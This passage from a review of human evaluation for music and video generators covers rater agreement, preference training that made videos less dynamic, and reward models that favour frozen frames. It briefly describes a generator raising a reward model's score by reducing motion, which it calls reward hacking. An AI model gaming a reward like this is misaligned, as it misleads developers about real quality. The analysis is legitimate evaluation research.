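|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen Large | 22.96 | 25.42 | 24.24 |
| MusicGen Medium | 17.35 | 17.08 | 17.28 |
| MusicGen Small | 14.67 | 13.43 | 14.11 |
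| MusicLDM | 10.45 | 14.02 | 12.17 |
| Stable Audio Open | 13.95 | 9.19 | 11.41 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 9.87 | 11.74 | 10.83 |
| Riffusion v1 | 10.75 | 9.12 | 9.97 |

Asking listeners about fidelity and musicality separately can reveal differences that a pooled score hides. Stable Audio Open would win 57% of comparisons with MusicLDM on fidelity but only 40% on musicality. The pooled scores give it 48%, which makes the two models look almost equal.

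The margins of error above also assume independent votes, but only nine people voted, and each cast between 3% and 16% of the votes. If their tastes are unusual, more votes from the same nine would not correct the ranking. A larger panel would be safer, since averages can be reliable even when individuals disagree. *Using perceptually defined music features in music information retrieval* (2014) found this for listeners' descriptions of most musical features.

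### Ten seconds of a song

*Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak et al., 2025) used far more raters. More than 2,500 people answered only six questions each, for a total of 15,600 answers. In half the questions, raters chose the clip they preferred, and in the other half, the clip that better fitted a set of three descriptive tags. They could not declare a tie. The clips came from 12 generators and a collection of real recordings, with 100 preference questions for each pair of sources.

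With so many raters, no one person's taste can dominate the ranking. But judging by the numbers, only one person answered each question, so there is no way to tell from the votes whether two people would agree about the same two clips.

The two studies rank some generators differently. Riffusion came last in MusicPrefs, where MusicGen Medium would beat it 63% of the time. In the larger study, Riffusion scored slightly above MusicGen Medium, making the two about even. The studies used different prompts, raters and questions, so it is hard to say why the rankings differ. The disagreement suggests that a ranking of music generators depends as much on the test as on the generators.

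Every clip in the larger study lasted ten seconds, which makes clips easier to remember and compare than long tracks but hides most of a piece's musical structure. At 120 beats per minute with four beats to the bar, ten seconds contain five bars, while an eight-bar phrase takes 16 seconds. Raters cannot hear whether a chorus returns, whether a riff becomes tedious by its tenth repetition, or whether a melody develops or wanders, so a generator that produces good loops can do as well as one that produces good songs.

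The way the researchers cut the clips may also have favoured some sources. For the commercial generators Suno and Udio, and for the real recordings, they avoided silence by taking the ten seconds with the highest average energy, which was probably often a chorus or climax. They could not select a passage in this way from generators that made only ten seconds of music. The selection may have widened Suno and Udio's lead over the smaller generators, but it cannot explain why they outranked the real recordings, which were cut the same way.

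Longer clips are not enough if raters stop listening early. In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) recorded how long people listened while comparing 4,027 pairs of generated tracks. The median track lasted 30 seconds, but the median listening time was 13.5 seconds. Track length correlated only weakly with listening time (0.28). Raters may have heard enough to judge sound quality, but many cannot have judged how a track ended.

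Music Arena, a public voting website, requires even less listening. Visitors type a prompt, receive two tracks and choose the first, the second, "tie" or "both are bad" (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025, *Music Arena*). They can vote after four seconds of each track, about two bars at the same tempo. The site hides the tracks' lengths and logs every play and pause, so an analyst could compare votes from people who heard a whole track with votes from people who heard only its opening. Modrzejewski and colleagues note that the field has no standard evaluation protocol, particularly for full songs with lyrics.

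### When the clips leave nothing to agree on

Agreement about music can also fall sharply because of the clips themselves. Batlle-Roca, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches*, asked 83 people with musical expertise to match excerpts rather than choose the better one. Each participant heard a reference excerpt and two others, and said which of the two, if either, matched its melody, harmony, rhythm, voice or timbre. At least three people judged each of the 300 sets.

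Fleiss' kappa for melody was about 0.60 for cover versions, known cases of plagiarism, and AI tracks that journalists and a rights organization had accused of copying. For 120 sets built with Stable Audio Open, kappa was 0.19 or lower on every attribute. Participants answered "neither" 52–64% of the time for these sets, compared with 17–34% elsewhere. If 58% of answers were "neither" and the rest split evenly, a kappa of 0.19 would mean that two people agreed about 53% of the time, compared with 42% by chance.

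The researchers blame their own method of making the clips. They tried to generate one excerpt that closely resembled the reference and another that resembled it less, but the process left artifacts and often lost the resemblance, so participants had little basis for choosing. Agreement on the tracks from the copying cases was close to agreement on human compositions, so AI-generated music as such was not the problem.

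This test measured matching, so it provides little evidence about how often people share preferences. It does show that expert listeners doing the same task can agree well on one set of clips and hardly at all on another. Researchers need to know that listeners could hear a difference between the clips before concluding that their tastes differ.

### Predicting the votes

Developers would like an automatic score to replace some of this listening. Meta trained its Audiobox Aesthetics model on ratings by 158 people. The model gives each clip separate scores for content enjoyment, content usefulness, production complexity and production quality. In *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) checked how often MusicPrefs raters had chosen the higher-scoring clip, leaving out ties. Ma and colleagues later tested the same scores against 1,340 decisive votes from Music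 Arena.

| Score | MusicPrefs fidelity | MusicPrefs musicality | Music Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content enjoyment | 57% | 60% | 64% |
| Content usefulness | 59% | 62% | 68% |
| Production complexity | 43% | 48% | 59% |
| Production quality | 59% | 60% | 68% |

Zhang and colleagues call the agreement with MusicPrefs very poor, since guessing would give 50%. Noise in the votes partly explains this. If raters really agreed about fidelity only 52% of the time, even a perfect scoring method could match at most about 60% of single votes. The production quality score matched 59%.

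But that ceiling is probably too low, because a later model did better. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on MusicPrefs and three other datasets. The model correctly predicted 72% of 206 MusicPrefs votes held back from training, and a version trained without any MusicPrefs votes predicted 69%. These figures are not strictly comparable with those in the table, but they suggest that the votes contain a good deal of information not captured by the aesthetics scores.

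Measured accuracy also depends on the kind of label. TuneJury correctly predicted 67% of the held-back single votes from the ten-second study. It reached 91% on pairs that its developers built from professional musicians' ratings, keeping only pairs whose average scores differed by at least half a point. Removing the close pairs explains part of this difference, so the 91% does not show that the model predicts professionals' preferences better than ordinary listeners'.

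Listeners' preference about production complexity reversed between the datasets. In MusicPrefs, the clip with less complex production won 57% of fidelity votes, while on Music Arena the more complex one won 59%. The Music Arena tracks came from newer and more varied generators, some of them commercial, and visitors were not judging clarity alone. A fixed rule such as "more complex is better" would therefore match the majority preference on Music Arena but contradict it in MusicPrefs.

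Other models came closer to the Music Arena votes. The best model in Ma and colleagues' comparison, trained on ratings of full songs, matched 74% of the votes. But Husain and Herremans (2026), in *APEX*, had much less success with 1,259 votes from a four-month period. They predicted each track's popularity and aesthetic quality, then trained classifiers to guess the winner from those predictions. Their best classifier reached an area under the curve of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Choosing the track with the higher predicted aesthetic quality gave 0.53.

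The classifier did better on instrumental tracks (0.69) than on tracks with vocals (0.56). Husain and Herremans suspect that faults in generated singing are hard to detect from the audio features they used. Listeners might also disagree more about voices than about instruments, in which case no single score could predict their votes well.

### Taste or error

Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that ratings of music drift especially strongly because preference depends on individual taste. In a small test consistent with this view, two of the researchers judged 30 pairs from Music Arena without seeing the visitors' votes. One agreed with the votes on 19 pairs and the other on 21, but they agreed with each other on 26.

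If everyone had the same taste and differed only through random error, these figures would mean visitors had chosen the worse track about 31% of the time. But each visitor had written the prompt and knew what the music was for, so someone who wanted quiet background music might reject a livelier track that two researchers both admired. Either explanation is possible, and 30 pairs are too few to be sure the gap is real.

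The larger dataset from Ma and colleagues has the same ambiguity. Raters who judged the same pair agreed about musical quality 72% of the time, with an alpha of 0.45, and about which track followed the instructions better 69% of the time. Narrow questions about faithfulness tended to produce high agreement for images, but it may be harder to decide whether a track is "melancholic" than whether a picture contains a cockroach.

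Playing the same pair to the same listener twice can separate taste from error, as the earlier example of inattentive and divided raters showed. To measure how much each contributes, let pᵢ be the probability that listener i chooses track A over track B on any one occasion, and let P be the average of pᵢ across listeners. A listener gives the same answer twice with probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)², while two different listeners agree with probability P² + (1 − P)². Averaging the first quantity over listeners and subtracting the second leaves

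repeat agreement − agreement between listeners = 2 × variance of pᵢ

If all listeners have the same preferences, the variance between them is zero, and they agree with each other as often as with themselves. Suppose two listeners agree 72% of the time. If each also gives the same answer only 72% of the time when asked again, all of their disagreement comes from error or indifference. If each repeats 86% of their answers, half of the 28% disagreement would have occurred even with one person answering twice, and the other half reflects lasting differences between people. To reliably detect a gap between 72% and 80%, a study would need about 450 pairs judged twice by the same person and about 450 judged by two different people.

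When listeners judge the same pair of tracks twice to test their consistency, the second hearing has to come late enough that they have forgotten their first answer. Otherwise they could repeat a mistaken choice from memory, and it would look like a stable preference. The experimenter should also reverse the order of the tracks, because a listener who tends to choose the second one can seem consistent if the order stays the same. In MusicPrefs, raters chose the second recording in 52.4% of decisive musicality votes.

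Even a well-run repeat test measures lasting differences between people, and some of these are not differences in taste. For example, a listener with poor headphones may miss the same hiss both times. The test also cannot reveal a bias that everyone shares.

None of these studies of generated music reports how often listeners made the same choice when asked again. The bibliography of *Perceptions of Diversity in Electronic Music* (2021) lists a 2019 conference paper on agreement about music similarity, between raters and within the same rater. But judging whether two songs are alike is a different task from judging which is better, so results for one may not hold for the other.

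Existing data could provide a rough check in the meantime. Raters in the dataset from Ma and colleagues scored their confidence in each vote from 1 to 5. If two people chose opposite tracks and both were confident, a difference in taste is more plausible than if both were unsure. Confidence is still weaker evidence than a repeated judgment, because people can feel confident about a choice they made carelessly.

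Music Arena could easily collect better evidence of how consistent its listeners are by showing returning visitors a pair of tracks they had judged weeks earlier. It already stores the tracks and gives each visitor a scrambled identifier that links their votes over time. However, the identifiers derive from details such as internet addresses, which members of a household may share. Some disagreements between two people would then look like one person changing their mind, and the site would underestimate its listeners' consistency.

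## Short generated videos: agreement and the preference for little motion

A generated video can be sharp, match its prompt and have no flicker, but still disappoint because almost nothing in it moves. Software can measure motion, so researchers can check whether training a generator on raters' votes changes how much motion it produces. The evidence here comes from clips of about 4 to 15 seconds, which raters can easily watch to the end.

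### Agreement on separate qualities

For *MSBench*, five computer vision researchers scored videos from 14 generators on a scale from 1 to 5, with a written description of each grade. The table gives the ICC for the average of the five raters and the reliability of a single rater, calculated from that ICC with the Spearman–Brown formula.

| Quality | Average of five raters | One rater |
|---|---|---|
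| Type of transition between shots | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Timing of cuts | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Camera angle, framing and movement | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Amount of motion | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Match to the scripted content | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Same faces across shots | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Same characters and objects across shots | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Physical plausibility | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Technical quality | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Same background across shots | 0.76 | 0.39 |
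| Aesthetic quality | 0.68 | 0.30 |

The paper attributes the low figures for aesthetics and backgrounds to personal taste. The videos may also have differed less in these respects. That would lower the ICC even if raters were just as careful, because an ICC is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from true differences between videos. Suppose each rater's scores contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the videos' true quality has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, one rater's reliability is 0.78. If true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, reliability falls to 0.28. Some of the 14 systems nearly always cut between shots when asked and others rarely do, but the systems differ little in visual quality.

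Raters agreed more about how much motion a video contained than about whether the motion was physically plausible. The instructions separated these two questions by telling raters not to give static videos extra credit for plausibility and by letting them answer "cannot judge" if too little moved. Otherwise, a video with no motion would count as plausible by default.

Raters agreed only modestly on which video was better overall. *MSBench* had three raters compare the same 30 pairs, with ties allowed, and reports 63.3% agreement and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.36. Both figures are rough because there were so few pairs.

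Raters also disagree on some narrow questions. In *EmoTrace-Bench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), five trained raters judged 896 videos from two generators. The raters knew which emotion each video was supposed to express but did not see the prompt. They said whether the emotion was present, whether it was weak or strong, and which of ten cues, such as facial expression, lighting or sound, supported it. Two raters agreed on the presence of the emotion 85.7% of the time (Fleiss' kappa 0.65), on its intensity 77.9% of the time (0.50), and on the cues 80.8% of the time (0.60). For 224 videos from a third generator, two raters reached kappas of 0.54 for presence, 0.50 for intensity and 0.58 for cues.

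Intensity is probably harder to judge because it has no natural boundary between weak and strong. Agreement on it was lowest for calm emotions, at 70.1% for contentment and 73.4% for awe. The videos may also have differed little in intensity. Wang and colleagues paired each prompt for a weak emotion with one for a strong emotion, but their automatic evaluator assigned the same intensity to both videos in 18% to 48% of the pairs, depending on the generator.

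### What training and comparison rules changed

*Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 89 papers on video generation. Only eight described training for raters whom the researchers had recruited themselves, and only two used agreement between raters to check the quality of the judgments. The paper proposed a protocol, T2VHE, that gives raters a definition of each quality, two or three things to look for, and worked examples. Zhang's team tested it on 2,000 pairs of clips from five generators, with five raters per group. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha.

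| Question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.224 | 0.339 |
| Consistency over time | 0.178 | 0.288 |
| Motion quality | 0.164 | 0.321 |
| Match to the prompt | 0.145 | 0.236 |
| Ethical standards | 0.055 | 0.107 |
| Personal preference | 0.195 | 0.284 |

Alpha for motion quality almost doubled after training. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of five raters would have a reliability of about 0.50 before training and 0.70 after. It would take about twelve untrained raters to reach 0.70.

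The trained raters agreed more closely with experienced crowdworkers than the untrained raters did, but the crowdworkers had received the same training, so the higher agreement may reflect shared instructions rather than better judgment. The motion question asked which clip had the more natural, smooth and physically correct motion, but the guidance also required raters to consider whether there was enough motion. A rater comparing a smooth but nearly still clip with a lively but flawed one had to decide whether the quality or the amount of motion mattered more.

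T2VHE also changed which pairs raters compared. It replaced simple win rates with the Rao–Kupper model, a version of Bradley–Terry that allows for ties. If generators i and j have strengths pᵢ and pⱼ, and θ is at least 1, then

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + θpⱼ)

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With θ = 1.5, two equally strong generators each win 40% of comparisons and tie 20%. If i is three times as strong, it wins 67% of comparisons, loses 18% and ties 15%.

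Raters began with pairs that automatic scores could not easily separate. The software updated its estimates of the generators' strengths after each batch, skipped many comparisons between clearly unequal generators, and stopped when the ranking was stable. This cut the average workload from 2,000 pairs to 1,068 without changing the ranking. About three-quarters of the skipped pairs involved Gen2, the strongest generator, so the estimate of its lead became less precise. Raters are likely to agree less often under this rule, because it removes the easiest pairs.

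### Votes that made a generator move less

Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), based mainly at Snap, studied the effects of training a video generator on such votes in *DenseDPO*. They generated two 5-second clips for each of 30,000 prompts, selected to involve real movement such as dancing or sport. Two raters judged each pair on its match to the prompt, visual quality and consistency over time, and a reviewer corrected apparent errors. Raters could call a tie, and about 10,000 pairs had a winner.

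The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a generator on preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. Their generator makes a video by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. For training, the software adds noise to a finished clip and measures the generator's error in working out how to remove it. Let s(x) be this error for clip x, minus the error of a frozen copy of the original generator. The training loss for a pair is

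−log σ(β × [s(loser) − s(winner)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the generator gets better at reconstructing winners relative to losers. The formula has no separate term for motion, so if the winners tend to be calmer, training pushes the generator towards calmer videos.

The next table shows scores for motion and image quality from VBench, an automatic test suite, on two sets of prompts about movement, VideoJAM-bench (128 prompts) and MotionBench (419 prompts).

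| Generator | Motion, VideoJAM-bench | Motion, MotionBench | Image quality, VideoJAM-bench | Image quality, MotionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.2 | 83.7 | 55.9 | 56.3 |
| DPO on ordinary pairs | 80.3 | 72.6 | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| DPO on motion-matched pairs, one label per clip | 84.7 | 80.0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| DPO on motion-matched pairs, one label per second | 85.4 | 84.7 | 60.9 | 61.5 |

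Training on ordinary pairs improved the images but reduced motion, especially on MotionBench. In one example, the prompt was for a dancer making precise, isolated movements. The original generator produced deformed limbs. After training, the limbs were right, but the dancer hardly moved.

### Pairs with the same motion

To stop raters from choosing between different amounts of motion, Wu and colleagues made both clips in a pair from the same real video. They mixed that video with two different samples of noise,

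starting point = (1 − η) × real video + η × noise

and let the generator remove the noise. They chose η between 0.65 and 0.8. The early steps of noise removal mostly decide the overall movement, and this method skips them. With η = 0.75 and 40 steps, for instance, the generator performs only the last 30. Both clips therefore keep roughly the movement of the real video but differ in details such as hands and faces.

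Both clips in a pair also need the same η. When the researchers used different values, the clip closer to the real video usually won. The generator soon learned to fit those labels, but its videos did not improve. It may have learned to recognize traces of the η value instead of the faults that raters disliked.

Matching the motion prevented all of the loss on VideoJAM-bench but only about two-thirds of it on MotionBench, so the raters' choices between calm and lively clips may not fully explain it. Small differences in motion could have remained within the matched pairs, or this kind of training may reduce motion for other reasons.

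Image quality improved slightly less than with ordinary pairs. The researchers attribute this to the many good regions the two clips share, which DPO treats as part of a winner in one clip and part of a loser in the other. To test this, they blurred the centre of 5,195 photographs and ran both versions through an image generator. Blurring raised the generator's error even in the parts they had not blurred. DPO increases the error on losing examples, so it can make the generator worse at parts that were fine.

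Labelling each second separately reduces this problem. Matched clips show the same action at the same moment, so raters can compare them second by second. DPO then applies each label only to its own second and ignores ties. Labelling 10,000 pairs this way took about as long as labelling 30,000 pairs as whole clips. More than 80% of the pairs had a winner in at least one second, whereas only about a third had a winner when raters judged whole clips.

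In over 60% of pairs, each clip won at least one second. The researchers take this as evidence that artifacts appear at different times in the two clips. But random error could produce a similar figure. Suppose one clip is better throughout and raters choose the wrong one in 20% of seconds. All five labels would then agree in only 33% of pairs, and each clip would win at least one second in the other 67%.

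A control makes it less likely that the variation between the one-second labels was all noise. Wu and colleagues trained another generator on the majority of the one-second labels in each pair, and it performed much like the one trained on whole-clip labels. Its image quality on VideoJAM-bench was 59.7, against 59.8 for whole-clip labels and 60.9 for separate one-second labels. If the labels had differed only through random error, taking the majority should have removed some of that error and improved the generator. The control also suggests that raters were not simply more accurate when they judged short segments.

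### Random errors and a shared preference

In another control, the researchers reversed some of the one-second labels. The table gives results on VideoJAM-bench. The scores for visual quality and match to the prompt come from VisionReward, a reward model trained on human judgments of videos, and the scores for image quality and motion come from VBench.

| Training labels | Visual quality | Match to prompt | Image quality | Motion |
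|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.192 | 0.770 | 55.9 | 84.2 |
| One-second labels | 0.376 | 0.863 | 60.9 | 85.4 |
| 20% reversed | 0.368 | 0.846 | 58.1 | 84.9 |
| 40% reversed | 0.250 | 0.782 | 55.4 | 84.3 |
| Half as many, none reversed | 0.305 | 0.806 | 56.1 | 84.3 |

With 20% of labels reversed, the generator kept 96% of its gain in visual quality and 82% of its gain in match to the prompt, but lost more than half of its gain in image quality. With 40% reversed, it kept 32% of the gain in visual quality, 13% of the gain in match to the prompt and none of the gain in image quality.

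The earlier formula for random flips predicts this kind of steep decline. When a win rate is near 50%, 100 labels with a 20% error rate estimate it about as precisely as 36 error-free labels would, but 100 labels with a 40% error rate are equivalent to only 4.

Halving the number of labels did more harm than reversing 20% of them, although by that count it should have done less. One possible reason is that halving the labels left the generator with fewer different clips to learn from, while reversing them did not. Differences between training runs could also account for some of the gap.

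Motion stayed at or above its original level in every row, whereas training on ordinary pairs cut it to 80.3. Random errors mostly reduced how much the generator improved, while the original votes, without deliberately added errors, moved it in an unwanted direction. More votes of the same kind would not correct this, just as more votes did not correct the preference for strong colours in the earlier example.

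The two experiments are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers reversed labels only in pairs with matched motion. Reversing them in ordinary pairs would probably have reduced both the shift towards calm videos and the improvement in quality. At an error rate of 50%, the labels would contain no preference for calmness or quality.

### Do raters undervalue motion?

Wu and colleagues say that raters often favour slow clips without artifacts, and compare this to a preference for longer text answers. But calm scenes are easier to generate, so raters may be rejecting faults that come with motion, such as a third leg on a running figure, which is hardly a bias. The raters' instructions also asked about the prompt, visual quality and consistency, and did not list the amount of motion separately.

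Raters could like motion and still choose the calmer clip most of the time, if lively clips have more visible artifacts. Suppose motion adds 0.3 Bradley–Terry points to a clip's appeal and an artifact subtracts 1.5. If 60% of lively clips and 20% of calm ones have an artifact, raters choose the lively clip in 43% of comparisons. If 20% of both kinds have one, they choose the lively clip in 56%.

Training can go wrong even if every vote in this example is reasonable. The generator receives a winner and a loser, without the reason for the choice. It can avoid the losing clips' faults by learning to draw moving limbs correctly or, perhaps more easily, by moving the limbs less.

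It therefore matters whether artifacts accompany motion. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Aware Evaluation for High-Quality Video Generation*, had raters mark ten kinds of artifact in 80,000 clips from three open generators. Their automatic detector was right 80.0% of the time when it examined ten evenly spaced frames, and 84.4% when it examined frames around the moments of strongest motion. This is indirect evidence for their premise that fast passages contain more artifacts. But the second method also selected short runs of neighbouring frames, which would make flicker and sudden changes easier to detect wherever they occurred.

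Raters do not seem to judge a clip's quality only by how much of it is faulty, and other features, possibly including motion, may affect their ratings. In *GeneVA* (Kang, Silva and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers drew boxes around artifacts in 16,356 generated clips and rated each clip's visual quality from 1 to 7. The correlation between quality and the share of the clip covered by boxes was −0.26, so coverage accounted for about 7% of the variation in ratings. Each clip had only one rating, and noise in single ratings weakens correlations. Area is also a poor measure of severity, because a small distorted face can spoil a clip more than a large patch of odd texture.

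Preference training can reduce motion even when the preferences do not come directly from raters, so a loss of motion after training does not prove a human bias either. Wu and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which preference training made other generators' videos less dynamic. One of them, *VideoDPO*, used a combination of automatic quality measures to choose the winners.

Raters can also recognize a lack of motion when asked about it. In a user study with the VideoJAM-bench prompts, participants found the generator trained on one-second labels much more dynamic than the one trained on ordinary pairs, and about equally good in other respects. Since they could apparently see the difference, the original votes more likely reflect how raters weighed motion against other qualities, or which faults came with it, than a failure to notice it.

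A more direct test would pair calm and lively real recordings of the same subject, filmed with the same camera and free of generation faults. If raters still preferred the calm recordings, artifacts could not be the reason. Adding the same fault to either recording would then show how many votes an artifact loses a clip, and whether a lively clip loses more. The prompts would need to call for movement, because raters could reasonably prefer stillness in a video of a sleeping cat.

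### Reward models and the frozen frame

A reward model can learn to associate motion with losing comparisons even if raters never disliked motion. Wu and colleagues tested two reward models on 10,000 generated clips. They compared each clip with a frozen version that repeated one of its frames for the full five seconds. VisionReward scored the frozen version higher in 68% to 71% of cases, depending on which frame they repeated. VideoReward did so in 18% to 20%.

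A preference for still videos could come from avoiding artifacts, since a video without motion can't flicker or show a limb bending the wrong way. But the prompts asked for movement, which a still video doesn't provide. A generator rewarded by VisionReward's overall score could raise that score by making its videos move less, which would be reward hacking if the videos got no better.

The researchers attribute the difference to how the two models calculate an overall score. VisionReward answers questions about 64 aspects of a video and combines the answers using weights learned from human choices between videos. VideoReward simply averages its separate scores, so the weights cannot reflect a preference against motion. Wu and colleagues report that VisionReward's developers found that human preference correlated negatively with object movement and positively with smoothness over time.

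That negative correlation would appear if raters disliked movement, but also if moving objects had more faults. A statistical model that included every fault could separate the two explanations, but automatic scores miss some faults, so motion can get a negative weight because it predicts the missed ones. The models in the frozen-frame test also differ in their training data, so the method of combining scores may not be the only reason for the gap between them.

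The Snap study measured its results with VisionReward, whose preference for still videos makes those results harder to interpret. The researchers reported the model's separate scores for motion, quality and consistency instead of its overall score. After training on ordinary pairs, the motion score on VideoJAM-bench fell from 0.680 to 0.535, in line with VBench. The other scores could still be too high for calm videos, so the user study and the independent VBench measures are important checks.

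High agreement with human votes would not reveal this fault if the two videos in each test pair had the same amount of motion. The table shows how often automatic scorers chose the human favourite in the motion-matched pairs, excluding pairs that people judged to be ties.

| Scorer | One-second segments | Five-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 61.2% | 51.2% |
| LiFT | 65.0% | 55.5% |
| VideoReward | 71.9% | 59.7% |
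| VisionReward | 72.5% | 62.1% |
| GPT-o3, judging the whole input | 70.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-o3, majority over one-second segments | 70.0% | 70.6% |

The first four are reward models trained on human judgments of videos. VisionReward was the most accurate of them, although it failed the frozen-frame test. Its bias toward still videos could do little to lower its accuracy here, because the two clips being compared moved in much the same way. Developers should therefore test a video reward model on frozen copies as well as on human votes. If the prompts clearly require movement, the frozen-copy test needs no new ratings, like the test that uses louder copies of speech clips.

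All the scorers did worse on whole clips, except when GPT-o3 judged each second separately and the majority decided. That majority was right 70.6% of the time, whereas five independent judgments, each right 70% of the time, would produce a correct majority 84% of the time if one clip were better throughout. GPT-o3 may have repeated the same mistake from one second to the next, and the human labels for whole clips contain errors too. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-o3 could spot distorted faces and limbs but did not understand complex movements such as cartwheels, partly because one second is too short to show them.

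### Newer generators

The Snap study used one generator from 2025. If raters mainly reject artifacts, the penalty for motion should shrink as generators become able to produce movement without them, but it should persist if raters prefer calm videos for their own sake.

*MSBench* (November 2026) fitted weights for four groups of automatic scores to raters' choices between pairs of videos from newer systems. Dynamic quality, which combines the amount of motion with physical plausibility, and faithfulness to the script each got a weight of 0.41. Visual quality got 0.10 and consistency between shots 0.08. Systems with more motion and more plausible physics therefore tended to do well, which is some evidence that raters did not strongly prefer stillness.

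However, the data only loosely determine the weights. Giving all four groups equal weight reproduced the raters' overall ranking of the 14 systems as well as the fitted weights did, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.83 without dynamic quality and to 0.81 without visual quality. The raters also compared videos of several shots and saw a summary of the requested action, so they may have noticed missing action more readily than Snap's raters did.

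Systems with more motion did not look less plausible either. Across the 14 systems, the correlation between average automatic scores for motion and plausibility was 0.62. It fell to 0.45 without VideoGen-of-Thought, which scored exceptionally low on plausibility. With so few systems, a correlation of 0.45 could easily be chance. The plausibility score is also unreliable for individual videos, although it is better at distinguishing between systems.

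Comparing generators does not show how motion and faults are related among clips from the same generator. A strong generator may produce more motion and fewer faults than a weak one, even if its clips with the most motion also have the most faults. DPO usually trains on pairs from a single generator, so developers need to know how often raters prefer the clip with less motion and whether the other clip had a visible artifact. Raters could provide this information by marking artifacts and the amount of motion separately before choosing the better clip.

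## Long videos: which faults raters catch

A rater comparing two twenty-minute videos may skip a scene with a fault, or forget it before deciding which video is better, whereas a rater can replay a five-second clip several times in a minute.

In *SLVMEval*, Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues (2026) measured how often raters catch a known fault in a long video. They used real videos because they judged that generators could not yet reliably make ones that were long enough. The videos averaged 19 minutes, and the longest was 2 hours and 54 minutes. The researchers copied each video and damaged a few clips in the copy, typically five, in one of ten ways. Crowdworkers then chose the better of the two versions. If each clip lasted ten seconds, five damaged clips would make up about 4% of an average video.

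| Fault | Candidate pairs kept | Raters chose the intact video | Faults noticed, if other raters guessed | Correlation of accuracy with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object colours changed | 62% | 96.8% | 94% | 0.02 |
| Contrast changed | 63% | 96.5% | 93% | −0.38 |
| Motion frozen | 75% | 95.9% | 92% | −0.43 |
| Visual style changed | 70% | 95.2% | 90% | 0.22 |
| Background replaced | 79% | 95.0% | 90% | 0.24 |
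| Resolution halved | 29% | 91.8% | 84% | −0.39 |
| Scenes mirrored | 54% | 88.2% | 76% | −0.46 |
| Order shuffled | 64% | 86.6% | 73% | 0.08 |
| Objects erased | 27% | 86.6% | 73% | −0.19 |
| Clips missing | 55% | 84.7% | 69% | −0.39 |

The estimate of how many faults raters noticed assumes that they guess when they miss a fault, and that half of those guesses are right. If n is the share noticed, accuracy is n + (1 − n)/2, so n = 2 × accuracy − 1. By this estimate, raters missed about 6% of the colour changes but 31% of the missing clips.

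The four faults with the lowest accuracy can leave every frame looking normal. A mirrored street looks like an ordinary street, and a video with a missing scene cuts to the next one. Raters can catch these faults only by comparing the video with its description or with the other version. The margins of error for these four are 4 to 7 points, so their order is uncertain, but as a group they are clearly below the top five.

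Some of the faults were easier to spot than their names suggest. According to the supplement to *SLVMEval*, the software changed the contrast by first inverting the brightness, as in a photographic negative, so the 96.5% does not show that raters notice a slightly dull picture. An image editor recoloured objects one frame at a time, which may have left a flicker that made the change easier to notice. Removing clips shortens a video, so raters could have identified the faulty video in some pairs from the running times alone.

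### What the raters knew and how much they watched

The instructions named the quality raters should judge and explained what would count as poor, such as objects in the description not appearing in the video. Without this help, a rater choosing the better video might not think to check for missing objects.

Raters saw both videos side by side with a seek bar and could skip ahead or replay any part. The two versions were identical apart from the damaged clips, so a rater could jump to the same moment in each and compare them directly. Videos that different generators make from the same prompt rarely match in this way.

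*SLVMEval* does not report how long raters watched, although the researchers used completion times to flag careless workers. The pay suggests that the researchers expected raters to skim. The project paid about 108 yen per task (408,520 yen for 3,793 tasks), at a rate meant to exceed Japan's average minimum wage, which was then a little over 1,000 yen an hour. That covers about six minutes at most, whereas watching two average videos in full would take 38 minutes.

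Raters can't have read much of the descriptions either. These averaged nearly 58,000 characters, roughly 10,000 English words, and were shown in English with a machine translation into Japanese. Many raters probably compared the two videos and used common sense to judge which one looked wrong.

### Faults that everyone could see

The accuracy figures cover only pairs that passed a visibility check. After choosing a video, each rater learned which version was meant to be better, then said whether the damage was clear in every affected clip, weak or partial, or absent. Raters could not answer this question until they had gone to the damaged passage and confirmed checking it. Five raters checked each pair, and Matsuda's team dropped the pair if any of them called the damage absent or if "clear" votes did not outnumber "weak or partial" ones. This left 2,472 of 4,239 pairs.

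The researchers collected both the choice and the check in one interface, so the accuracy figures probably come from the same people whose answers decided which pairs to keep. They also barred 227 workers from further tasks, partly for low accuracy on pairs that most others got right. Both steps raise the measured accuracy.

Halving a clip's resolution always removes detail, so all 446 candidate pairs with blur contained real damage. Yet in the 243 that were discarded, at least one of the five raters called the damage absent, even after going to the right passage. If raters had merely guessed on every discarded pair, their accuracy over all 446 would have been 62% instead of 91.8%. True accuracy was probably higher than 62%, because some raters did see the blur in those pairs.

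Failed edits may also explain the low share of pairs kept for erased objects. The software had to find an object and paint over it, and if it failed, raters had no fault to catch.

Even without these filters, the test would provide little evidence about which of two generated videos people prefer, because every pair had one fault and an obvious right answer. Raters comparing real outputs may have to weigh a missing scene in one video against stiff faces in the other, and two raters who notice both faults can still disagree about which is worse. The high accuracy shows that people can detect conspicuous faults in long videos when they know what to look for.

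### Did accuracy fall with length?

To test the effect of length, the researchers sorted the pairs for each fault from shortest to longest, divided them into 50 groups, and correlated each group's position with human accuracy on it. They describe this accuracy as relatively stable and the correlations as only weakly negative.

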